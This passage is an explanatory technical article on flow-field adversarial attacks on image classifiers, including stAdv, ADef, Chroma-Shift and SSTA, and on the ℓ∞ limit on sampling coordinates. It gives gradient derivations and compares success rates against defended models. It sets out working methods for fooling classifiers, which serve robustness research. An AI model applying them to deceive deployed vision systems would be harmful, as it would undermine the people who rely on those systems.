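# Flow-field adversarial attacks and the ℓ∞ limit on sampling coordinates

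## How a sampling grid turns one image into another

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong, although a person would still get it right. Most methods for making adversarial images add faint noise to the pixel values. A flow-field attack instead rebuilds the image from its own pixels, taking each new pixel's value from a slightly shifted position in the original.

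### Attackers, budgets and noise

Much of the research on these attacks assumes white-box access, meaning that the attacker knows the whole classifier, including its weights, and can compute how its output responds to any small change in the input. Few real attackers know that much. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), defends the assumption as a way to test a system against the worst case. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) object in *Trustworthy Machine Learning* that an attacker with this much access might as well change the prediction directly. White-box attacks are probably best understood as a way to measure a classifier's robustness. The attacker wants one particular wrong label in a targeted attack and any wrong label in an untargeted one.

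An attacker who could swap the image for a different one would always win, so a claim of robustness means little without a threat model, which specifies what the attacker may do. Jordan, Manoj and colleagues (2019) define a threat model as a function that takes an image and returns the set of altered images the attacker may produce from it, in *Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples*.

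In the most common threat model, that of additive attacks, the attacker adds a positive or negative number to every pixel value, and none of these numbers may exceed a noise limit δ in size. This is an ℓ∞ bound, since the ℓ∞ norm of a list of numbers is the size of its largest entry. It limits how much any pixel value can change, but not how many pixels change. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32×32 colour photographs, the customary δ is 8 on the 0–255 scale. Attacks inspired by geometry usually keep the additive limit too. For example, *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2026) uses a perspective transformation to craft its images but still holds them to an ℓ∞ limit on pixel values.

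Within such a set the attacker searches by gradient. The fast gradient sign method takes a single step: it computes how the classifier's loss (a number that grows as the prediction gets worse) depends on each pixel value, then pushes every pixel by δ in whichever direction raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and returns the image to the allowed set after each:

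$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t, y))\big)$$

Here *y* is the correct label, α is the step size and Π is the projection, which for an ℓ∞ bound clips each pixel's total change to between −δ and δ. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The runs ended at clearly different images with almost the same loss, so they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD.

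They also used PGD for adversarial training, in which the classifier learns from attacked images, generated afresh during training and carrying their correct labels. Formally, training looks for weights θ that minimise the loss at the worst allowed perturbation:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{d \in S} L(\theta, x+d, y)\Big]$$

where *S* is the set of perturbations the threat model allows. In 2017 this produced a CIFAR-10 classifier with 46% accuracy against a white-box PGD attacker. The method is expensive. If PGD takes *T* steps, each training batch needs *T* + 1 forward and backward passes where ordinary training needs one, and accuracy on unaltered images usually falls. NIST still counts it among the few defences that have held up, and still calls resisting such attacks without losing accuracy an open problem.

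### Reading positions

A flow-field attack keeps most of this setup but changes what the attacker controls. For each pixel of the output image, the attacker chooses a horizontal offset Δu and a vertical offset Δv. The output pixel at (u, v) takes its value from position (u + Δu, v + Δv) in the input image. The pairs (Δu, Δv) form the flow field, and the positions they give form the sampling grid. If every offset is zero, the output is identical to the input.

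*Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) introduced an attack in which each flow vector runs from an output pixel back to the input. If Δu = 1 everywhere, with u increasing to the right, each pixel takes the value of its right-hand neighbour, so the picture moves left even though the vectors point right. If the attacker instead pushed input pixels forward to new places, some output pixels would receive no value, leaving holes in the image, as Mucsányi and colleagues note. Reading backwards gives every output pixel exactly one value, though an input pixel may contribute to several output pixels or none.

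A reading position will usually fall between pixels. Bilinear interpolation then supplies a value by averaging the four pixels around it, with more weight on the nearer ones:

$$x'_i = \sum_{q} x_q\,\big(1-|u_i-u_q|\big)\big(1-|v_i-v_q|\big)$$

Here (u_i, v_i) is the reading position for output pixel *i*, and the sum runs over those four pixels. It helps to write the four values as A (top left), B (top right), C (bottom left) and D (bottom right), and to let *a* and *b* stand for how far the reading position lies to the right of A and below it, as fractions of a pixel:

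$$x' = (1-a)(1-b)A + a(1-b)B + (1-a)bC + abD$$

Suppose the output pixel sits at A and the attacker sets Δu = 0.25 and Δv = 0.5.

| Input pixel | Value | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, top left | 40 | 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375 | 15 |
| B, top right | 200 | 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 | 25 |
| C, bottom left | 60 | 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375 | 22.5 |
| D, bottom right | 120 | 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 | 15 |

The contributions add up to 77.5, so the pixel has risen by 37.5. That is nearly five times the largest change an additive attacker with δ = 8 could make, although the reading position has moved by at most half a pixel in either direction. If all four values had been 40, the same displacement would have changed nothing, so these attacks depend heavily on local contrast.

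Graphics programs used bilinear interpolation long before adversarial attacks did. Its use in these attacks goes back to 2015, when *Spatial Transformer Networks* (Jaderberg, Simonyan and colleagues) introduced a way for a classifier to transform an image before classifying it, for example by straightening a tilted digit. A small subnetwork takes the input and predicts a transformation. An affine transformation, which covers shifts, rotations, scaling and skew, needs only six numbers. A grid generator turns those numbers into sampling positions, and a sampler computes the values there. Xiao and colleagues used the same differentiable sampler but let the attacker set every sampling position separately.

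The effect of a flow field depends partly on the software's coordinate units and how it handles the image border. In the deep-learning library PyTorch, the resampling function *torch.nn.functional.grid_sample* takes coordinates that run from −1 to 1 across the image, whatever its size. On an image 32 pixels wide, one pixel is 0.0625 units under the default setting and about 0.0645 under the alternative, so anyone who states a limit in pixels has to convert it. By default, PyTorch's function treats everything outside the image as zero, whereas stadv, an open-source implementation of the 2018 attack, moves reading positions outside the image back to its edge.

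### What resampling can and cannot change

The four weights are never negative and always add up to 1, so a new value lies between the smallest and largest of the four pixels around the reading position. In the worked example, no displacement within the patch can take the pixel below 40 or above 200. A flow attacker therefore doesn't need to clip the result to keep the image valid, as an additive attacker does.

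The guarantee depends on the interpolation. Bicubic interpolation, a smoother alternative, can overshoot and return negative values or values above 255, according to the PyTorch documentation. Zero padding also weakens the guarantee at the border, because reading just outside a bright edge mixes in black that isn't in the picture.

Colour adds a further restriction. A colour image stores a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, and the sampler of Jaderberg and colleagues applies the same displacement to all three. The attacker therefore cannot make a pixel redder and leave its green and blue unchanged unless the surrounding pixels happen to allow it. On a 32×32 colour image, a flow attacker sets 2 × 1,024 = 2,048 free numbers, fewer than the 3 × 1,024 = 3,072 an additive attacker sets. On greyscale images, a flow attacker sets two numbers per pixel and an additive attacker sets one,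 but the extra number is largely redundant because each pixel still ends up with a single value and many displacements lead to the same one.

A small flow can change pixel values by large amounts. In an image of vertical stripes, one pixel wide and alternately black and white, a horizontal shift of one pixel turns every black pixel white and every white pixel black. Each value changes by 255, the largest change possible, yet a viewer sees the same stripes. Large changes also occur along the edges of objects in ordinary photographs. Where a dark object of value 30 meets a background of 220, a one-pixel shift changes the pixels along the boundary by 190, so an additive attack with a budget of 8 could not produce the shifted image.

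Mucsányi and colleagues call this a blind spot, because a classifier could withstand every additive attack within a small budget and still fail on a one-pixel shift that nobody would notice. They also find the opposite mismatch, where noise on a clean, even surface can fit the budget and still be visible to people. For this reason, Xiao and colleagues replaced the limit on pixel values with a smoothness penalty on the flow field. *ARMOR* (2026), which attacks classifiers that separate real images from fake ones, still includes a flow-field attack of this kind.

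### The gradient, and the kink at zero flow

To find a damaging flow field the attacker needs to know how the loss responds when a reading position moves. If the sampler simply copied the nearest pixel there would be nothing useful to compute, because a tiny move would either change nothing or make the value jump. Interpolation replaces the jump with a slope. Differentiating the formula for the four-pixel patch gives

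$$\frac{\partial x'}{\partial a} = (1-b)(B-A) + b(D-C), \qquad \frac{\partial x'}{\partial b} = (1-a)(C-A) + a(D-B)$$

Both expressions are weighted averages of differences between neighbouring pixels. In the worked example, the horizontal slope is 0.5 × 160 + 0.5 × 60 = 110, and the vertical slope is 0.75 × 20 + 0.25 × (−80) = −5. Moving the reading position 0.01 pixels to the right would therefore brighten the output by 1.1, and moving it 0.01 pixels down would darken it by 0.05.

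The chain rule connects this to the classifier. For output pixel *i* with colour channels *c*,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \Delta u_i} = \sum_c \frac{\partial L}{\partial x'_{i,c}} \cdot \frac{\partial x'_{i,c}}{\partial u_i}$$

and likewise for Δv. The first factor is the gradient with respect to pixel values, which an additive attacker also uses. The second depends only on the image and the reading position. The classifier may be extremely sensitive to some pixel, but if the neighbouring values are equal the product is zero and the attacker gains nothing there. With these gradients PGD carries over directly: step on the flow vectors, then project them back into whatever set the threat model allows.

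The gradient depends on only four pixels, so a much darker pixel three places away has no influence on it. In *Linearized Multi-Sampling for Differentiable Image Transformation*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2019) treat this as a serious defect when a network must learn large transformations, and they replace the gradient with one fitted to eight random samples around each reading position. An attacker who can shift each position by only a fraction of a pixel should be affected much less, since distant pixels are out of reach anyway.

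A more awkward problem arises at the starting point, zero flow, where every reading position has whole-number coordinates. *Morphing of Manifold-Valued Images inspired by Discrete Geodesics in Image Spaces* (2017) states that a bilinearly interpolated image is continuous everywhere but guaranteed to be smooth only where neither coordinate is a whole number. At whole-pixel positions the slope can change abruptly, because the reading position crosses from one set of four pixels into another.

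In the earlier example, the pixel of value 40 has a pixel of value 200 to its right. If the pixel to its left has value 90, moving the reading position right raises the output by 160 per pixel of displacement, and moving it left raises the output by 50 per pixel. An attacker therefore cannot darken this pixel with any small horizontal move. A program that computes only the right-hand slope returns +160, which wrongly suggests that a small step to the left would darken the pixel quickly.

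Jaderberg and colleagues acknowledge the kink and prescribe sub-gradients, which are stand-in slopes for points where no single slope exists. What a program actually computes at zero flow depends on how its author wrote the interpolation:

- The code of stadv rounds the coordinate down to find one pixel and adds 1 to find the next, so away from the far borders its slope at zero flow is the difference to the right-hand or lower neighbour. In the example that is +160.
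- *FlowNet 2.0* (2016), which describes a network for estimating motion between images, writes the same interpolation with one coordinate rounded down and the other rounded up. At a whole number the two coincide. Code that differentiated this version term by term would get a slope of 0, and an attack starting from zero flow would never move.
- The derivative printed in *Spatial Transformer Networks*, taken literally at a whole-pixel position, leaves only the pixel's own value, here 40, which is the slope on neither side.

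A small random starting flow avoids the worst of this. It moves almost every reading position off the whole-pixel lines and into one of the four squares around its pixel. The gradient there is exact but holds only within that square, and several random starts will try different squares. PGD may still not search flow fields as reliably as it searches noise. Mądry and colleagues found that every run reached about the same loss, but they ran their restarts on noise added directly to pixel values. Their finding may not extend to a search that has to cross kinks.

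## The 2018 attack that bends images smoothly (stAdv)

Xiao and colleagues call their attack stAdv. Several later attacks keep its sampler and replace its smoothness penalty.

### A margin loss and a smoothness penalty

The attacker picks a wrong label *t* and looks for the flow field *f* that minimises a sum of two terms:

$$\min_f\; L_{adv}(x,f) + \tau\, L_{flow}(f)$$

The first term is a margin loss taken from Carlini and Wagner, whose own attack (C&W) searches for a small additive change that produces a chosen label. If g(x′)_i is the classifier's raw score for label *i* on the altered image x′, then

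$$L_{adv} = \max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} g(x')_i - g(x')_t,\; \kappa\Big)$$

Xiao and colleagues set κ to 0, so the loss is the gap between the target label's score and the highest score among the other labels. If the target scores 3 and the best other label scores 7, the loss is 4. Once the target has the highest score, the loss is 0 and only the second term affects the optimization. That term favors a smoother flow field, so the final image tends to lie just past the classifier's decision boundary.

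The second term is the smoothness penalty:

$$L_{flow} = \sum_p \sum_{q \in N(p)} \sqrt{(\Delta u_p-\Delta u_q)^2 + (\Delta v_p-\Delta v_q)^2}$$

where N(p) is the set of pixels next to pixel *p*. This is a form of total variation, which engineers have long used for removing noise from images. It adds up the differences between adjacent flow vectors and ignores how long the vectors are.

If each pixel has four neighbours and one pixel moves by half a pixel while the rest stay still, the sum counts each of the four differences twice. The penalty is therefore 8 × 0.5 = 4, or 0.2 after multiplying by the weight τ = 0.05. A 10×10 block that moves together by half a pixel differs from its surroundings only along its border, so its weighted penalty is 2. A hundred isolated pixels making the same move would have a weighted penalty of 20. If the whole image shifts uniformly, the penalty is zero,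 whether the shift is half a pixel or ten. Adding a uniform shift to any other flow field also leaves its penalty unchanged. Mucsányi and colleagues therefore describe this threat model as allowing any translation. They also point out that a change with a low penalty can still be visible, as when a small ball jumps a long way across a large, still image and people notice it immediately.

The penalty also enforces smoothness less strictly than its name suggests. If the displacement along a row of pixels rises from 0 to 1, the differences between neighbours add up to 1 whether it rises in a single jump or in ten steps of 0.1. The penalty is therefore the same for a tear as for a gentle stretch. Ruling out tears requires a limit γ on the difference in displacement between each pair of neighbours. *Efficient Certification of Spatial Robustness* (Ruoss, Baader and colleagues, 2021) describes stAdv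 as a relaxation of such limits into a continuous loss.

To minimise the sum, Xiao and colleagues used L-BFGS, a standard solver that estimates the objective's curvature from recent gradients to choose better steps than plain gradient descent. Unlike PGD, the attack has no projection step, because every flow field is allowed. L-BFGS is designed for smooth objectives, but this one has kinks at zero flow from both the sampler and the penalty. The penalty's square root has no derivative where two neighbours move identically, so a program has to add a small constant under the root or define a gradient there. The success rates suggest that the kinks did little harm, at least against undefended classifiers.

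### Results with and without defences

On MNIST (28×28 greyscale handwritten digits), stAdv produced the chosen wrong label in 99.95%, 99.98% and 100% of attempts against three undefended classifiers. On CIFAR-10, it succeeded nearly as often against a wide ResNet-34 with about 46 million parameters (98.84%) as against a ResNet-32 with about half a million (99.56%).

These rates were unremarkable even in 2018, since additive attacks also beat undefended classifiers almost every time. The more informative test was on classifiers that had already been through adversarial training with additive attacks. Xiao and colleagues tried three versions of that training, using images from the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), images crafted against an ensemble of networks, and images from PGD. The noise limit δ was 8 on CIFAR-10 and about 77 on MNIST, where digits survive much heavier noise. Against the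 PGD-trained classifiers the attacks succeeded at these rates:

| PGD-trained classifier | FGSM | C&W | stAdv |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, model A | 4.4% | 2.96% | 48.38% |
| MNIST, model B | 9.0% | 3.0% | 49.82% |
| MNIST, model C | 2.1% | 0.98% | 28.13% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 | 22.8% | 21.4% | 49.19% |
| CIFAR-10, wide ResNet-34 | 14.9% | 13.9% | 31.6% |

Across all fifteen combinations of classifier and training method, stAdv succeeded between 28% and 50% of the time. Xiao and colleagues summarise the two additive attacks as succeeding less than 10% of the time, which is true on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10.

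The paper leaves some doubt about whether the attacks were recomputed against each defended classifier or the images were reused from attacks on the undefended ones. The low C&W rates may be a sign of reuse. Mądry and colleagues' own PGD-trained CIFAR-10 classifier got only 46% of images right under white-box PGD, so I would expect a strong additive attack to succeed more than 21% of the time. Targeted attacks are harder than untargeted ones, which may explain part of the gap. If the images were reused, the stAdv rates probably understate what an attacker with full access could do.

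A defence that needs less computation is to blur the image before classifying it, replacing each pixel with the average of the 3×3 block around it. According to Xiao and colleagues, this restores accuracy to around 70% on FGSM images and around 80% on C&W images. On stAdv images, it restored accuracy to between 59% and 80% on MNIST, depending on the model, and to only 45% and 50% on the two CIFAR-10 networks. A likely reason is that averaging cancels noise of mixed signs but does not move a displaced edge back.

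However, either kind of attack can get around the blur if the attacker knows about it. Averaging is differentiable, so the attacker can treat the blur as an extra first layer of the network and compute gradients through it. When Xiao and colleagues did this, stAdv's success rate went back to nearly 100%.

### Could people tell?

For their human study, Xiao and colleagues altered 600 images from a set compatible with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk saw each original beside its altered version for two seconds, then took as long as they liked to choose the more realistic one. In 2,740 judgements, the 93 participants chose the altered image 47.01% of the time (±1.96 points), compared with the 50% expected if they could not tell the two apart.

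That is close to chance, but the workers probably did slightly better than guessing. This assumes the stated margin is a 95% margin, which would be about 1.9 points for this many judgements. The question was also lenient, because an image can look realistic and still differ visibly from the original, and two seconds is little time to find a bent line.

The altered photographs came from an attack on Inception-v3, a standard ImageNet classifier. Fooling adversarially trained classifiers on MNIST and CIFAR-10 may require larger distortions, and the study provides no evidence of how those distortions look to people.

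### What the arrows along the edges mean

Xiao and colleagues also drew their flow fields as arrows over the images. On a handwritten 0 that the classifier reads as a 2, the arrows cluster along the outline of the digit. Neighbouring arrows mostly point the same way, though they sometimes differ along the edge. On a CIFAR-10 aeroplane that is misclassified as a "bird", the largest displacements are also near the edges of the object. When a photograph of a mountain bike is attacked with "goldfish", "Maltese dog" and "tabby cat" as separate targets, nearly 90% of the flow is on the bike each time, and its directions depend on the target.

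They take this to suggest that edges matter for misleading classifiers, and connect it with the idea that neural networks extract edges in their early layers. The pictures are too weak to support this, because the flow gradient vanishes in flat regions whatever the classifier does. Even a classifier that was equally sensitive to every pixel would give an attacker reason to move only the edges. Arrows in flat regions are even less informative, because many different flow vectors there produce the same image, and the penalty may simply have pulled them towards the values of their neighbours.

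The pictures show where the attack changed the image. In the bike example, the changes are concentrated on the bike, although other objects in the photograph presumably have edges too. This suggests that the classifier was more sensitive to changes on the bike, but the evidence is weak because it comes from one photograph with three targets. A proper test would compare the displacement at edges of equal contrast on and off the object.

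It's also debatable how much these flows bend shapes. In *Pareto Adversarial Robustness*, Sun, Li and Lin (2021) looked at flow attacks on three image collections. Whatever value of τ they chose, they saw mostly local rearrangements of pixels where colours change sharply, and no coherent change to the object's shape. They say this is because local rearrangement is already enough to fool the classifier and nothing in the objective refers to shape.

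Measurements from Xiao and colleagues partly support describing the flow as smooth. They report the typical length of the flow vectors and the typical difference between neighbouring vectors, both as root mean squares. With four neighbours per pixel, the average figures imply that adjacent vectors differ by about 8% of their typical length on MNIST, 40% on CIFAR-10 and 68% on the ImageNet-compatible photographs. The digits therefore bend smoothly. Neighbouring pixels in the photographs still tend to move in similar ways, but "smooth" overstates how similar their movements are.

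### An attack without a displacement limit

A more basic problem with the comparison to additive attacks is that FGSM and C&W had to keep every pixel within δ of its original value, while stAdv could move any pixel any distance if the improvement in the margin loss outweighed the penalty. Its higher success against defended classifiers could reflect their vulnerability to displacement or stAdv's looser constraint.

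Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that limits on pixel values don't suit their attack, and offer the smoothness penalty and the human study instead, but neither sets a perturbation budget. The flow sizes they report don't provide one either, because they give no unit and an average over all pixels can hide a few large displacements at the edges. *Joint Adversarial Training* (2019) therefore argues for capping the displacement itself rather than an indirect measure such as total smoothness. The next section covers a cap of this kind.

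The ranking of stAdv and C&W depends on the set-up. Aydin, Sen and colleagues (2021), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples by Spatial Chroma-Shift*, attacked adversarially trained ResNet-50 classifiers with their own implementation of stAdv and a library version of C&W. stAdv fooled the PGD-trained classifier on 27% of images, and C&W fooled it on 68%. C&W also did better against the FGSM-trained classifier (66% to 30%) and the ensemble-trained one (91% to 74%), reversing the 2018 order. The networks and attack settings differ too much to tell which ranking is correct. The 2018 results therefore show only that training on bounded noise doesn't make a classifier safe from displacement. They don't show how much displacement it takes to fool such a classifier, or whether displacement is more dangerous than bounded noise.

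Researchers still use stAdv as a test, and its budget still doesn't match those of the additive attacks. *TaFD* (Xie, He and Fang, 2026) includes it among the attacks that a single classifier should withstand. At test time, the additive attacks have fixed noise limits and run for 100 steps, while stAdv keeps the default settings of its published code and the ten steps used in training.

### ADef and its measured displacements

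Alaifari, Alberti and Gauksson (2018) independently developed a similar attack, *ADef*, and did measure how far the pixels moved. At each step, their method treats the classifier as linear and solves for a small flow field that would make its scores for two labels equal.

Let *m* be the lead of the correct label over some wrong one, and let h_i be the gradient of the wrong label's score minus the correct label's score with respect to the flow vector at pixel *i*. To a first approximation, a flow field *f* closes the gap if the products h_i · f_i add up to *m*. Many fields satisfy this, and ADef takes the one with the smallest sum of squares:

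$$f_i = \frac{m}{\sum_j |h_j|^2}\, h_i$$

Suppose the lead is 2 and only two pixels matter, with horizontal gradients of 3 and 1. The squares sum to 10, so the pixels move by 0.6 and 0.2, which gains 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.2 = 2 and cancels the lead. The classifier isn't linear, so the attacker applies this field, recomputes the gradients on the deformed image and repeats until the label changes. This took between four and seven rounds on average. In each round, the attacker can consider several wrong labels and choose the one that needs the smallest displacement.

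ADef smooths the flow field with a Gaussian filter rather than a penalty, then rescales it so that it still closes the gap under the linear approximation. The formula also implies that the arrows concentrate at edges because, as Alaifari and colleagues note, the field is small wherever the image is flat, provided the classifier's gradient is moderate.

They measure a flow field by its longest vector, and count an attack as successful only if that vector is at most 3 pixels long. On undefended classifiers they found:

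| Classifier | Success | Average largest displacement | Average largest change in pixel value |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-A | 99.85% | 1.20 pixels | 190 |
| MNIST-B | 99.51% | 1.08 pixels | 195 |
| Inception-v3 (ImageNet) | 98.94% | 0.60 pixels | 52 |
| ResNet-101 (ImageNet) | 99.78% | 0.56 pixels | 48 |

The last column is converted to the 0–255 scale. On photographs 224 or 299 pixels wide, the attack typically succeeded without moving any pixel more than about 0.6 pixels, but some pixel value changed by around 50, six times the usual δ for CIFAR-10.

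Even 0.6 pixels is probably more than an attacker needs. ADef minimises the sum of squares, which favours long moves at the most sensitive pixels. In the example above, moving both pixels by 0.5 would also gain 2 and lower the largest displacement from 0.6 to 0.5. An attack designed to cap displacement would spread the movement this way.

Alaifari and colleagues also measured how smoothing the flow field affects the attack. Without smoothing, ADef fooled Inception-v3 on 99.12% of images, with an average largest displacement of 0.53 pixels. With a very wide filter (standard deviation 8 pixels), the success rate fell to 67.54% and the average displacement rose to 1.17 pixels. They caution that the 3-pixel cut-off may be too strict for smooth fields on large images, where a longer displacement can still be hard to see. Still, a classifier can look much more robust to deformation if the tester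 allows only smooth deformations.

Alaifari and colleagues' results on defended MNIST classifiers are more favourable to PGD training than those for stAdv. ADef succeeded on 6.67% of images against one PGD-trained network and 20.35% against the other. The second has the same layers as Xiao's model C, on which stAdv reached 28.13%, so the two attacks may be closer than the headline figures suggest. Training on ADef's own images worked less well, with ADef still succeeding on 54.16% and 45.07% of images and PGD on all of them. Alaifari and colleagues wanted tests on ImageNet before drawing a firm conclusion. Sun and colleagues later found the same tendency on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Caltech-256, a collection of object photographs. Stronger PGD training raised accuracy under flow attacks but tended to lower it under attacks that rotate and shift the whole image.

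### Moving only the colour, or only the main object

Two later attacks try to make the displacement harder to see. People notice distortions in brightness more readily than distortions in colour, so Aydin and colleagues' Chroma-Shift attack moves only the colour. It converts the image to a format with one brightness channel and two colour channels, applies the flow field to the colour channels, and converts the result back. Outlines stay in place, so the attack needs no smoothness penalty. Unlike ordinary flow attacks, however, it can produce red, green or blue values outside the valid range, because it combines one pixel's brightness with another pixel's colour. This can happen where a black pixel takes its colour from a red neighbour.

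One version of Chroma-Shift also enforces a real displacement limit by passing each component of the flow through a function with values between −1 and 1, so no colour moves a full pixel horizontally or vertically. On CIFAR-10 this version succeeded on 88.8% of images, compared with 98.1% for the unlimited version and 97.3% for stAdv. Aydin and colleagues had first removed 1,467 of the 10,000 test images for not being colourful enough, so the rates for ordinary photographs would probably be lower. An obvious defence is to convert every image to greyscale, which discards the altered channels. But losing the colour information also lowered accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images from 93.7% to 86.3%.

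*SSTA* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) warps the colours together but restricts the area it warps. A separate network picks out the most prominent object, and the attack warps only the pixels inside that region. If the attack fails after a set number of steps, the region grows. SSTA replaces the smoothness penalty with a small limit on the flow, which also changes as the attack proceeds. It fooled four of five ImageNet classifiers every time and the fifth on 99.86% of images.

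Both groups ran human studies that tested stAdv more strictly than the original one. Aydin and colleagues set no time limit and asked whether the second image was the same as the first or slightly distorted. Participants answered "the same" for 87.01% of untouched copies, 77.53% of Chroma-Shift images and 50.51% of stAdv images. Liu and colleagues gave people 100 seconds per image and let them zoom in. Participants reported a change in more than 90% of their judgements of stAdv images, against about 30% for Chroma-Shift and 11% for SSTA. So stAdv images can pass for real photographs at a glance, but people often notice the distortion when they compare them carefully with the originals.

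The size of the advantage is harder to determine because stAdv has no displacement limit and therefore no standard strength. Both groups had to choose how strongly to run it, and that choice affects how subtle a rival attack looks by comparison. On LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look, Aydin and colleagues scored stAdv at 0.021, while Liu and colleagues scored it at 0.16, nearly eight times as high, on photographs from the same 2017 competition. They attacked different classifiers, which may account for some of the difference.

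## The ℓ∞ limit on sampling coordinates, and why it is strong at edges and weak in flat regions

Jordan and colleagues gave flow attacks the hard limit that stAdv lacks. Each reading position may lie at most ε pixels from the pixel's own place, horizontally and vertically:

$$|\Delta u_i| \le \varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad |\Delta v_i| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every pixel } i$$

This is an ℓ∞ limit because ε caps the largest entry in the flow field, just as δ caps the largest noise value. Jordan and colleagues wanted a threat model closer to human perception, so they combined several kinds of small changes and limited each one separately.

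### A square around every pixel

The allowed reading positions for a pixel fill a square of half-width ε centred on it. This makes the projection step of PGD simple, because the attacker can clip the two components of each flow vector separately. With ε = 1.6, a vector of (2.1, −0.4) becomes (1.6, −0.4).

The limit does not restrict how neighbouring pixels move relative to each other. Once ε exceeds half a pixel, the reading positions of two neighbours can cross, and once it reaches 1, any pixel can copy any of its eight neighbours exactly. An attacker could then scramble fine detail throughout the image while staying within the limit. Ruoss and colleagues observe that independent moves of up to one pixel can already make an image look visibly pixelated. Jordan and colleagues keep stAdv's smoothness penalty in their attack, which makes such images less likely, but the threat model still allows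 them.

A Euclidean limit caps the length of each flow vector, so the allowed displacements form a disc instead of a square. Alaifari and colleagues measure displacement this way, and *Joint Adversarial Training* uses the same kind of limit during training. A disc of radius ε fits inside the square of half-width ε, which has about 27% more area and corners 1.41ε from the centre. An ℓ∞ limit of 1.6 pixels therefore allows a diagonal move of almost 2.3 pixels.

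The extra room helps the attacker most on diagonal edges. Suppose the brightness rises by *s* per pixel in its steepest direction. If that direction is horizontal, a small move changes the pixel by at most ε*s* under either limit. If it is diagonal, the maximum is still ε*s* under the disc limit but 1.41ε*s* under the square limit. So under the square limit, turning a picture by 45° can change how vulnerable it is, for reasons unrelated to how people see it. The square is convenient for computation but seems to have no perceptual justification.

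A robustness figure "at half a pixel" is hard to interpret without knowing the shape of the limit. Ruoss and colleagues tried to prove that one MNIST classifier withstands every flow within a limit. Their more precise method succeeded on 74% of images when the limit was a disc of radius 0.5 pixels, and on 50% when it was a square of half-width 0.5. It succeeded on 33% for a disc of radius 0.7, which reaches almost to the corners of that square.

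Unlike a noise limit, a flow limit doesn't define a distance between images. Flow fields of different sizes can produce the same image, as Alaifari and colleagues note, and a flow may turn one image into another when no flow can reverse the change. If an image is black except for one white pixel, a flow with ε = 1 can erase that pixel by sampling a black neighbour instead. No flow can restore it, because an all-black image has no white to sample. With additive noise, if one image is within δ of another, the reverse is always true.

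### How far is 1.6 pixels?

Jordan and colleagues set ε to 1.6 pixels on CIFAR-10 and separately limited shifts of the whole image to 3.2 pixels. In PyTorch's coordinates, which run from −1 to 1, these limits are exactly 0.1 and 0.2, so the researchers probably chose them in those units.

If so, the true limit may have been slightly smaller, though the difference of 0.05 pixels hardly matters here. Up to version 1.2.0, PyTorch by default placed −1 and 1 at the centres of the outermost pixels rather than at the outer edges of the image, which makes 0.1 equal to 1.55 pixels at this width. The toolbox that Jordan and colleagues released with their paper, *mister_ed*, requires PyTorch 0.4 or later, so it dates from the period of the older default.

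Image size matters much more. On an image 224 pixels wide, the same 0.1 is 11.2 pixels, seven times as many as on an image 32 pixels wide. Both limits are 5% of the image width, so they allow objects to move by the same share of the scene, but the attacker on the larger image can read from a far bigger neighbourhood of pixels. ADef's results suggest that attackers don't need 5% on large photographs. Its largest displacement per image averaged about 4% of the width on MNIST and about 0.2% on ImageNet. Anyone who carries a limit over from small images to large ones has to decide whether to keep the same number of pixels or the same percentage of the width.

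*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) tested whether people notice changes at these sizes, using stAdv with bounds of 0.025, 0.05 and 0.1 on photographs from 100 ImageNet classes. Participants saw the original and the altered image in random order, for one second each with a quarter-second blank between them, and judged whether the two were the same. They reported a difference in 8%, 17% and 37% of pairs, and in 4.1% of pairs that were identical. If the bounds are in coordinates from −1 to 1 and the photographs were 224 pixels wide, the largest bound allows the 11.2 pixels mentioned above. These results don't establish that people usually miss moves of 11 pixels, because an attack need not use its whole allowance and one second per image is very little time to compare two photographs.

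Whole-image movements fit the limit in some cases. A shift fits if neither its horizontal nor its vertical part exceeds ε, so a shift of 3.2 pixels, which Jordan and colleagues allow as a separate attack, is twice too long for their flow limit. Rotations are less obvious, because pixels far from the centre move further. If a pixel lies *x* to the right of the centre and *y* below it, a rotation by θ gives it the displacement

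$$\Delta u = x(\cos\theta - 1) - y\sin\theta, \qquad \Delta v = x\sin\theta + y(\cos\theta - 1)$$

or its mirror image for the opposite direction of turn. The corner pixels of a CIFAR-10 image are 15.5 pixels from the centre along each axis. Jordan and colleagues allow rotations of up to 7.5°, which move a corner by about 2.2 pixels along one axis and 1.9 along the other. Both exceed 1.6, so this rotation is outside the flow limit even though the middle of the image barely moves.

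On CIFAR-10, the largest rotation that fits within a limit of 1.6 pixels is about 5.6°. Jordan and colleagues mention 5° as a rotation that might break a flow limit near the borders, but on CIFAR-10 it stays within this limit because the corners move only 1.4 pixels. On an image 224 pixels wide, a 5° rotation moves the corners by 10 pixels, and the same limit would allow rotations of only 0.8°.

A rotation is nevertheless a very smooth flow, because the displacement changes at a constant rate across the whole image. At 7.5°, adjacent flow vectors differ by 0.13 pixels everywhere. Ruoss and colleagues are therefore wrong to say that even small rotations require a loose smoothness limit γ because of a singularity at the centre of rotation. Their practical advice to certify rotations by other methods still stands, since 0.13 exceeds the loosest finite γ they tested, 0.1. On its own, the ℓ∞ limit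 rejects a gentle 7.5° turn and accepts a flow that scrambles neighbouring pixels, the reverse of what most viewers would prefer.

### How much one pixel can change

Jordan and colleagues show in three short lemmas how local contrast determines the effect of the limit. The lemmas consider a single colour channel and assume ε is at most 1, which keeps the reading position in one of the four squares of pixels that meet at the pixel's own position.

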